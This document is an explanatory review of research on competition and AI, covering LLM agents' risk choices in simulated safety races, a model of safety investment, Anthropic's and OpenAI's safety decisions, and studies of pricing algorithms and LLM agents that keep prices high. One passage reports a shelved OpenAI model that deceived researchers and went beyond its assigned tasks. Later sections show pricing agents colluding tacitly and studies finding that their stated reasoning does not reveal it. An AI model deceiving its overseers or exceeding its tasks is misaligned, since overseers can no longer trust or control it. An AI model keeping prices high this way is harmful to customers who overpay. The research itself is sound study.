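Instructions mattered more than any of these factors. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Depending on the model, the rate of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. Among people, attitude to risk made almost no difference. An AI agent that makes such decisions for a company may therefore take about as much risk as the company tells it to.

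Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so adding more rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4-nano's rate rose sharply from 54% with one rival to 84% with two, but the extra rival may not have caused the increase, because the payoffs and the prompt also changed and there was no two-company race that matched the new setup.

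In these larger races, with no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which seems consistent with a fear of falling behind. With the boldest descriptions, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front, rather than because leading made them choose it.

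The models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report quiz results for the seven models in the table.

### When accidents cost customers

Competition can also make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the agency that used it, rather than the provider, loses reputation or pays fines.

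Let *m* be the number of firms, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's. Tsoy compares what a firm gains from a small cut in its own accident costs with what the whole industry gains from the same cut. The ratio is

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ).

This is always above 1. With γ = 1/2, it is 4/3 for two firms and 7/3 for five. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes business from its rivals. Because it gains this business without bearing its rivals' losses, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The rivals' losses are a pecuniary externality, like the old firm's loss to a cheaper newcomer.

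But firms that invest more in safety than is best for their industry may still invest less than they would with less competition. The table shows the level of safety behind each firm's product, calculated from Tsoy's formulas, again with γ = 1/2, and with accident costs that halve whenever safety training doubles. Levels are scaled so that two competing firms choose 100. "Market welfare" is the industry's profit plus what customers gain from buying the products, not counting any direct harm that accidents do to customers.

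| Number of firms | Chosen by competing firms | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

At every size of market, the firms choose more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Yet each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, because safety training costs the same however much a firm sells, and each firm now sells less. With two or five firms, the level is also too low for market welfare. (All this applies while firms add to the provider's work. The provider's return grows with the number of firms it serves, so in a large enough market it does all the safety training itself, and further firms then raise the level.)

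The provider invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it captures only part of what they gain. Suppose firms pay by subscription, the provider gets half of the gains, and its training data is only partly relevant to each firm's work. At one plausible level of relevance (ρ = 1/2 in Tsoy's notation), the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If the firms make up the difference, their products are no less safe, but each has paid separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but nobody arranges this because each firm negotiates alone.

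Tsoy also models the effects of perfectly enforced regulation. A minimum safety standard for either the provider's model or the firms' products never lowers total safety, and a standard for products raises it if it is stricter than what firms would otherwise choose. Tsoy notes that weak regulation can backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one provider and one firm. If a standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies increase investment without reducing profits, but the public pays for them.

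Making the provider share the firms' existing liability for accidents has no effect on safety, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms through higher fees. Adding liability beyond what firms already bear increases investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes AI less profitable, which gives everyone less reason to invest.

### Who bears the harm

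Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training. This matters because the effect of competition depends on who bears the harm. Suppose one of three firms can prevent an accident by spending 2.

| Who loses from the accident | The firm, if it decides alone | The three firms, if they decide together |
|---|---|---|
| The careless firm loses customers worth 3 to its rivals | Spends 2 | Spend nothing |
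| Each of the three firms loses 1 | Spends nothing | Spend 2 |
| Outsiders lose 3 | Spends nothing | Spend nothing |

Tsoy's model resembles the first row. The industry loses nothing when customers move to a rival, so the firms would jointly prefer not to pay to keep them from switching. A disaster that ruins every developer, as in Gan's model, where each lab counts only a third of the damage, resembles the second row. Competition therefore gives a developer a reason to fix a chatbot that misleads customers, but no similar reason to prevent a disaster that would hit its rivals just as hard. In the third row, even perfect cooperation among the firms would not protect outsiders.

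However, making careless parties bear the consequences isn't always enough to make them careful. In the laboratory race, only the player who took the risk suffered the setback, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time because it moved them closer to the prize. By contrast, safety in Tsoy's model costs money but doesn't slow a firm down or make its product less useful, so a firm gains no lead by neglecting it.

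The competing firms in the model use AI rather than develop it. Tsoy also sketches a version with several AI providers, in which firms find it costly to switch between them. In that version, competition lowers the providers' fees but doesn't change their spending on safety. If this is right, the model gives no reason to expect competition among AI developers to make them more or less careful.

### What the companies have done

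Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, promised to pause developing and deploying more capable models if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

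Anthropic cited competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

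This reasoning fits the case in which two firms would each slow down if they expected the other to. But it is weak evidence that competition has already made Anthropic less careful. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise in anticipation. It would also have had a reason to blame competitors if its real motive had been to save money. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had shown little interest in acting. Some of the protections might also be impossible for one company to provide, even if it had no competitors. A RAND report had found that the highest level of security against theft of a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

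The same announcement also gives evidence that competitors raised their standards. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own, and that it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The revised policy also adds requirements, including regular public reports on risk and outside review of them in some circumstances. The company therefore loosened one commitment, the promise to pause, while tightening others, so neither change alone shows how its overall level of care has changed.

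OpenAI showed restraint in September 2026 when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

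The decision shows that a company in a fierce race can still hold back a finished product, but it doesn't show why. A model that deceives its users and acts without permission tends to drive customers away, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales, as Tsoy's firms do. It may equally have been following its own safety standards, or worrying about regulators at a time when other AI leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. OpenAI may also have lost little by holding the model back, since it had released three other models that same month. And cancelling a release doesn't mean that research on the next model slowed down.

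Neither case can settle whether competition makes developers less careful, because nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done with fewer rivals. Both companies faced intense competition when they made these decisions, yet one relaxed a promise and the other withheld a product. The public record is also selective, because a company has more reason to announce that it cancelled a launch for safety than that it cut a month of testing. Better evidence would be how long each company tests its models, and whether that time shrinks after a rival's release.

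## How can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

Customers lose when sellers hold back from cutting prices. Secret deals to fix prices have long been illegal, but rivals can sometimes keep prices high by reacting to one another, without an agreement or even a message. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and it is one of several ways pricing software could raise prices without its owners speaking to each other.

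### Undercutting and patience

The standard starting point is the Bertrand model of price competition. Suppose two firms make an identical product at a cost of 6 per unit. In each period, 100 customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper, as long as the price is no more than 10. If both firms charge 10, each sells 50 units and makes a profit of 200. But a firm that drops its price to 9.99 sells all 100 units and makes 399. Its rival then has a reason to charge 9.98, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches 6. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 6 and make no profit. Any price above the one-shot equilibrium price is *supracompetitive*.

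Now let *n* such firms meet in every period. They all charge 10 and share the profit of 400, until someone undercuts. After that they all charge 6 forever, which is the grim trigger again. A firm that undercuts gets almost 400 once and then nothing. A firm that keeps its price at 10 gets 400/*n* in every period, which is worth (400/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. The high price therefore holds if

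(400/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 400, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which firms can sustain the price of 10, is 1/2 for two firms and 4/5 for five. At δ = 0.6, two firms can sustain that price because each gets 500 from cooperating and only 400 from cheating. Five firms cannot, because cooperating would bring each of them only 200, less than the 400 from cheating.

A "period" here is the time rivals take to respond to a price cut. If firms discount the future at 10% a year and rivals take a year to respond, δ is 0.91 and up to 11 firms can keep the price high. If software responds within a day, δ is 0.9997 and more than 3,800 firms can keep it high. Nobody expects thousands of firms to collude like this, so impatience can't be the main obstacle. The firms also have to settle on the same high price and expect the same punishment, and the formula doesn't show how they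 would.

The more general result, known as the *folk theorem*, shows that collusion is possible but gives no reason to expect it over many other outcomes. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the example, the threat that sustains a price of 10 also sustains 7 or 8.35 at the same discount factor, because a lower price reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment by the same proportion. Charging 6 forever is an equilibrium too. To find out which outcome particular programs reach, someone has to specify how they learn and then run them.

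### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with *Q-learning*, a simple method by which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of all the future profit, discounted by δ, that would follow from charging that price in that situation. In every period the program goes through four steps:

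1. It finds the row for the current situation, which here means the prices both sellers charged in the previous period.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest number in that row, but sometimes tries a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and the new situation.
4. It moves the number in the cell it has just used part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the profit plus δ times the highest number in the new row.

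Suppose the cell holds 100, the profit is 8, the highest number in the new row is also 100, and δ is 0.95. The new estimate is 8 + 0.95 × 100 = 103. If the program moves the cell 15% of the way toward that estimate, the cell becomes 100.45. Nothing in the table refers to a rival's motives, and nobody tells the program how customers behave or asks it to collude.

Calvano and colleagues had two of these programs compete, each with 15 prices to choose from. The products were slightly different, so the more expensive seller kept some customers, and the one-shot equilibrium price was about 47% above cost. The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, was about twice as far above cost. Each program's table had 3,375 cells. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less and less, until neither had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods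 in a row.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn what they would in the one-shot equilibrium and 100% if they earn what a monopoly would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

High profits alone don't show why neither program undercuts the other, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price after both had finished learning. The other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. This punishment is shorter than a grim trigger, but it can still be enough to deter undercutting. In the Bertrand example with two firms and δ = 0.95, a firm that undercuts gains 200 at once, but two periods of zero profit then cost it 190 + 180.5 = 370.5 in discounted terms.

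Two controls support the view that the programs had learned to use punishment. When they had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish anything, the profit gain nearly disappeared. When δ fell to 0.35, it dropped to 16%, of which up to 12 points could come from the gaps between the 15 allowed prices. (It rose slightly when δ fell further, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing δ also changes how fast the programs learn.)

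### Punishment or a failure to learn?

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) re-examined the same kind of Q-learning and concluded that the simulations are not enough to show that it systematically learns collusive strategies. They also object that the learning takes far too long to matter to a firm, and that both firms would have to choose suitable software. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that they deliberately chose slow learners to study where learning ends up.

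The other explanation for high prices is that the programs never learn that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes several such results. In one, two identical programs with no randomness always try the same price at the same time, so neither gets data on what it would earn by charging less than the other. In another, programs with too little memory to retaliate against a price cut still reach high prices if they try too few alternatives.

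Pricing programs can arrive at the collusive price by mistake if each assumes that its sales depend only on its own price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates a market with two sellers and no costs, where each seller's average demand is 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price, meaning the one-shot equilibrium, is 1.56, and the collusive price, which maximises joint revenue, is 2.08. If the two prices happen to rise together by 1, each seller's demand falls by only 0.6, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. Each program then underestimates how sensitive customers are to its own price, and the best price on that estimate is 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08, the collusive price. If the two prices vary independently, each program observes that its demand falls by 1 when its own price rises by 1, and prices settle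 at 1.56. In three runs with identical settings, one result was near the competitive price, one was near the collusive price and one was in between.

If prices are high because sellers' programs mistakenly ignore rivals' prices, each firm has a reason to buy better software. Wu and Zeevi prove that a seller whose program takes rivals' prices into account earns more than sellers whose programs ignore them, and that prices become competitive once every seller has such a program. But if prices are high because firms punish price cuts, a smarter program would leave the price where it is, since it would account for the price war that a cut would start.

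By this standard, Calvano and colleagues' programs seem to have kept prices high more through learned retaliation than through mistakes. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, both programs were playing an exact best response in about half of the sessions, and on average a program could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a best response. But their strategies were very rarely optimal in every situation, including those that arise only after one of them has deviated. Both explanations may be partly right, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) lists both learned retaliation and statistical mistakes as sources of high prices.

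### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can stay high even when neither seller threatens the other or makes a mistake. One seller in their model uses a *no-regret* algorithm. *Regret* is how much more a seller would have earned per period by charging the best single price throughout, against the same prices from its rival. With a no-regret algorithm, regret shrinks towards zero over time whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property.

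The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every period, regardless of what the learner does. Costs are zero, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. A learner that charges *p* is cheaper with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 1/2, so the learner settles on that price and earns 0.25. The random seller charges less than 1/2 half the time. When it does, it gets the customers at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 overall. Customers pay 0.375 on average.

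The learning algorithm keeps its price high because it can't predict its rival's price. To win sales more often, it would have to lower its own price in every period, including those in which the rival would have charged a high price anyway.

The random seller can do much better with a different distribution. For example, it can charge almost 1 in 37% of periods and otherwise draw a price between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that a learner charging *p* is cheaper with probability 0.37/*p*. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price close to 1 its best choice. When the learner charges that price, the random seller is cheaper in the other 63% of periods, at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically.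 They prove a weaker result for every no-regret algorithm. If the other seller does at least as well as it would with evenly spread random prices, both sellers earn some fixed fraction of monopoly revenue, but the guaranteed fraction is small.

The random seller could profit briefly by always charging just under the learner's price, but the learner would soon respond by cutting its own price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if the learner meets a stricter no-regret condition, no pricing program does noticeably better against it than the best fixed distribution of prices. The learner can't do noticeably better either, so the two programs are very nearly in a Nash equilibrium. The learner's reaction deters the random seller from undercutting, as a threat would. But the learner would react in the same way to any change in its market, and a regulator searching its code would find no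 punishment rule.

### Testing for regret

The stricter condition is also the basis of a proposed legal test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) defines a seller as not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to its market. The test measures this by *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates whether a different price would have earned more in the same periods. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, prices settle into a pattern in which no seller would gain by replacing one price with another. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, those prices are competitive.

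Ordinary regret can miss collusion because it only compares a seller's earnings with what a single fixed price would have earned. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium, but Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned Seller 1 more, because it would lose the benefit of charging the two groups differently, so its ordinary regret is zero. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Calibrated regret counts that gain, so it detects the collusion.

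In the model without threats, one of the two sellers would also fail the test. With evenly spread prices, the random seller earns 0.125, but it would have earned almost 0.5 by always charging just under the learner's price of 1/2. The random seller fails because calibrated regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, which ignores the price cuts that would have followed. A learner with no calibrated regret passes, although it also profits from the high prices, so a regulator that tested only the learner would find nothing wrong.

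An auditor doesn't need the program's source code for this, but does need to estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices, so the original test required the program to try every price occasionally. The auditor also can't see the seller's costs, so a seller passes if any cost within a plausible range would make its prices sensible. A firm with a cost of 6 that matches its rival's price of 8 has obvious regret, but a firm with a cost of 8 would have none, so the first firm can pass by pretending its cost is 8 if the auditor considers that plausible. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes the requirement to try every price, but confirms that sellers can still pass by pretending to have higher costs.

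### Two sellers, one language model

So far each seller has had its own program. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, model two sellers who both take pricing advice from the same large language model. In one of their examples, the sellers choose between a high and a low price, with these profits:

| A seller's own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1.5 |
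| Low | 3.5 | 2 |

Charging the low price earns a seller 0.5 more whatever its rival charges, so the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, the language model is in a high-price or a low-price mode, and the sellers can't see which. Each seller separately asks the model for advice and follows it. The advice matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call *output fidelity*.

If ρ is 0.5, the advice is pure noise and the two sellers' prices are unrelated. Sellers who charge high then earn 2.25 on average, and those who charge low earn 2.75. If ρ is 0.85 and the two modes are equally likely, the sellers get the same advice 74.5% of the time, so when one charges high, the other usually does too. High prices now earn 2.62 on average and low prices 2.38. A seller could still gain 0.5 by ignoring advice to charge high, but anyone who compares only the averages will conclude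 that charging high earns more.

The company that supplies the model makes this comparison when it retrains the model on the sellers' results, so it makes the high-price mode more frequent until the model is in that mode 84.6% of the time. Beyond that point, a seller that gets low-price advice is nearly always undercutting a rival that charges high prices, which makes low prices look profitable again. At 84.6%, both sellers charge high prices in about 61% of periods, and each earns 2.74 on average, compared with 2 if both always charged low prices.

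With these profits, high prices can last only if ρ is above 0.789. Even at ρ = 0.85, a model that starts in the high-price mode less than 15.4% of the time drifts towards always recommending low prices. Chance also affects the outcome if the supplier retrains on little data. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations at each batch size, starting with the two modes equally likely. High prices prevailed in 15% of runs when the supplier retrained after every period, and in all runs when it retrained after every 64 periods. They point out that AI companies release major new models only every 6 to 12 months, and that firms tend to reduce the randomness of a model's output when they want consistent prices, which raises ρ.

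The shared mode is the weakest part of the model. Two separate conversations with the same language model don't share a random draw, so the mode has to stand for something that affects both answers in the same period, such as market news that appears in both prompts. The model also assumes that the supplier learns how profitable its advice was and doesn't correct for the rival's behaviour. Cao and Hu note that real sellers may feed in their own sales histories, which could lead the language model to give them different advice. In a June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, they add that using different suppliers, adding noise and following the advice less closely each push the market towards competition. Their theory describes a risk under particular conditions, and they don't measure how often real sellers meet those conditions.

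### What counts as collusion?

The revised title drops the word "collusion", and it is debatable whether the word fits. The table compares the four mechanisms with an ordinary price-fixing deal.

| Why prices stay high | Did the sellers agree? | Is there punishment? | Who fails the calibrated regret test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners secretly fix a price | Yes | Often | Both, unless they fake their costs |
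| Programs learn to retaliate | No | Yes | Both |
| Programs don't discover that undercutting pays | No | No | Both |
| One seller's random prices meet a learner | No | No | Only the random seller |
| Both sellers follow one model's advice | No | No | Both |

A definition based on agreement covers only the first row, unless choosing the same supplier counts as agreeing. A definition based on intent covers little more. The owners of Q-learning programs ask only for profit, and the sellers who share a language model may not know that they share it. Intent would cover an owner who picks a program because it is known to keep prices high, and an owner could do that with any of these mechanisms.

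Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment supports them. They reason that firms would soon drop software that kept prices high merely because it was bad at pricing. This definition is easier to apply to programs than to people, since an investigator can force a program to cut its price and watch how its rival responds. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result undermines the reasoning behind the definition, because their two programs neither punish nor price badly, and customers still pay about three quarters of the monopoly price.

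The remaining option is to judge the outcome. Comparing prices with costs is not enough, because in Calvano and colleagues' market even the competitive price was 47% above cost. Calibrated regret is a better measure, but it can't distinguish a seller that colludes from one that is just incompetent. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, any firm can use a good pricing algorithm.

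A seller also fails the test if it declines to undercut its rival only because it expects the rival to follow. In a 1988 case, the American judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. It is hard to see how a human manager could obey such an order, but a firm could do so by installing a program that responds to its rivals' prices without trying to predict how they will react.

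## How much do AI pricing agents collude, and does the law reach them?

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, which is far too slow for most shops, but a language model can set a sensible price from the first day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such models also keep prices high, and have since repeated the experiment on a newer model.

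The experiment used Calvano and colleagues' simulated market with two sellers. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. A run lasts 300 periods. In each period, a language-model agent chooses a price after seeing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. It also sees notes it wrote in the previous period. It doesn't know the formula for demand and can't send its rival a message.

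Fish and colleagues told each agent to treat its owner's long-run profit as its top priority, and they compared two endings for that prompt. In the first, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

Across 21 GPT-4 runs per prompt, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The second prompt's prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, 15% above that level. The first prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopoly's. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would usually sell more, the agents said yes all 20 times, so the difference wasn't due to useful information in the second prompt.

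In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the first prompt on GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high. Prices averaged 1.79, 22% above the competitive level. The profit gain was 43% on Calvano and colleagues' scale, where 0% is competition and 100% is monopoly.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that wording affected prices there too. The first prompt led to prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs. The second did so in only 29%, and its average price was below the competitive level. A shopkeeper who happens to mention undercutting in the prompt may therefore get a competitive agent from one company's model and a mildly collusive one from another's.

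### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues' explanation is that the agents avoid cutting prices partly because they expect retaliation. To test this, they reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Its price rose by 0.04 on average. A sentence that recommended undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. So the notes do affect the price, but 0.04 is small next to the 0.22 by which even the second prompt's average exceeded the competitive price. (Worries that recur every period could add up to more.)

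The retaliation was too mild to deter a price cut. Fish and colleagues estimate that an agent with the first prompt lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival cut by 10 cents, and would lower it by about 2 cents in total if the rival kept its lower price. For example, if both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 32.7 per period. A seller that drops to 1.60 earns 36.3 at first, and would still earn 34.7 after its rival eventually came down to 1.76.

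The estimate is an average over all price changes, so the agents may react more strongly to a large cut. If they don't, they are avoiding price cuts to prevent a price war that their rival wouldn't start, and a better program could profit by undercutting them. Fish and colleagues found some support for this when they paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second. The agent using the second prompt charged less and earned more.

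Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that, across nine models, agents' stated reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion. An investigator therefore can't rely on agents' answers or notes to determine whether they colluded.

### Sellers that differ

Two copies of one model are probably the easiest case for collusion, and real competitors are rarely that similar. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same market with a small open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek and introduced one difference between the sellers at a time. They ran each condition ten times, ending a run when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Patient agents were told to use a discount factor of 0.95. Myopic agents had a discount factor of 0, which means that only today's profit counts.

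| The two sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, but one model is less than half the size | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program | 1.51 to 1.58 | 2 to 8% |

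A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish the rival for cutting them. In a typical run, the uninformed seller stayed at 1.60 and the informed one stayed just below, at 1.55. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, the program didn't respond to the model's attempts to hold a steady price, and the two sellers' prices never settled. (The table gives the lower of their two final prices.) A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model kept a fairly stable price from early on, and the smaller one gradually followed it.

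Fish and colleagues also tried to make their agents less patient by telling them that early profit is better than late profit, but the average price was 1.69 with or without the instruction. Keppo and colleagues gave their myopic agents a much more extreme instruction, to ignore the future altogether, so the ordinary impatience of a firm that needs cash may not be enough to bring prices down.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, all patient. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that more competitors break up collusion. But they measured every increase from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join. The last two columns below use the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

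| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Rise above the right competitive price | Share of the way to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

On this measure, collusion weakens with four or five sellers but doesn't disappear, and customers of four sellers overpay by about as much as customers of two. The 15% is an underestimate, because the five sellers never settled on a price and 1.51 is the lowest that any of them charged at the end. Agreement also takes longer with more sellers, rising from an average of 195 periods for two to 542 for four.

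The results were less reassuring when Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller conditions with GPT-5-mini, for five runs each. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, agents with unequal patience 36% more, and agents with unequal data 42% more. Differences between sellers still lowered the price, but even the lowest of these averages, 2.00, is above the monopoly price. Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although either would have earned more that same day by charging more. GPT-5-mini seems to take whatever its prompt suggests to an extreme rather than calculate what is profitable.

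### Markets that mix companies' models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in this market and gave them models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at the minimum. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

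The table shows the profit gain of two sellers that use the row's model when the other two sellers use the column's model.

| Own model | Rivals use Gemini | Rivals use Claude | Rivals use DeepSeek | Rivals use GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude | 95% | 79% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 87% | 39% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT | 17% | −32% | −48% | −15% |

Four GPT sellers' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, which is more than a monopoly would have charged. This drove away so many customers that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss the high prices and think the market was healthy.

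The high prices of the Gemini and Claude sellers came more from habit than from threats. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They cut their prices over about the next 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting, so prices stayed where the early cuts had left them. When a rival newly undercut them after that, Gemini sellers cut their own prices 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%.

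This inertia determines who gains. In the market that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The lower price gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. Economists call this *price leadership*, where the leader keeps its price high and loses sales to followers who charge slightly less. Without Gemini to follow, four DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of only 24%.

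Firms that choose their software by profit might end up with the combination that is worst for customers. Suppose each pair of sellers in the table picks a model together. If their rivals use Gemini, the most profitable choice is Claude, and if their rivals use Claude, it is Gemini. Gemini with Claude is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in the table in which each pair sticks to one model. It also has the highest total profit and an average price of 2.08, slightly above the monopoly price. Some of the gaps between models are small enough to be chance, and a new release from any of the developers could change the ranking. Still, the example shows that prices need not fall when sellers compete to find the most profitable software.

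The market with one seller from each company came closest to competition, with an average price of 1.41 and half of its runs near the competitive outcome. Mixing models did not generally have this effect. The profit gain averaged 31% across all mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee interprets the results for particular pairs to mean that Gemini raises prices wherever it appears. None of those individual effects is statistically significant after correction for testing seven mixtures, although the pattern fits the opening prices.

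GPT's effect on stability is much clearer. Prices became stable in only 6 of the 60 runs in which two GPT sellers faced two sellers using another model, compared with 50 of the 60 two-model runs without GPT.

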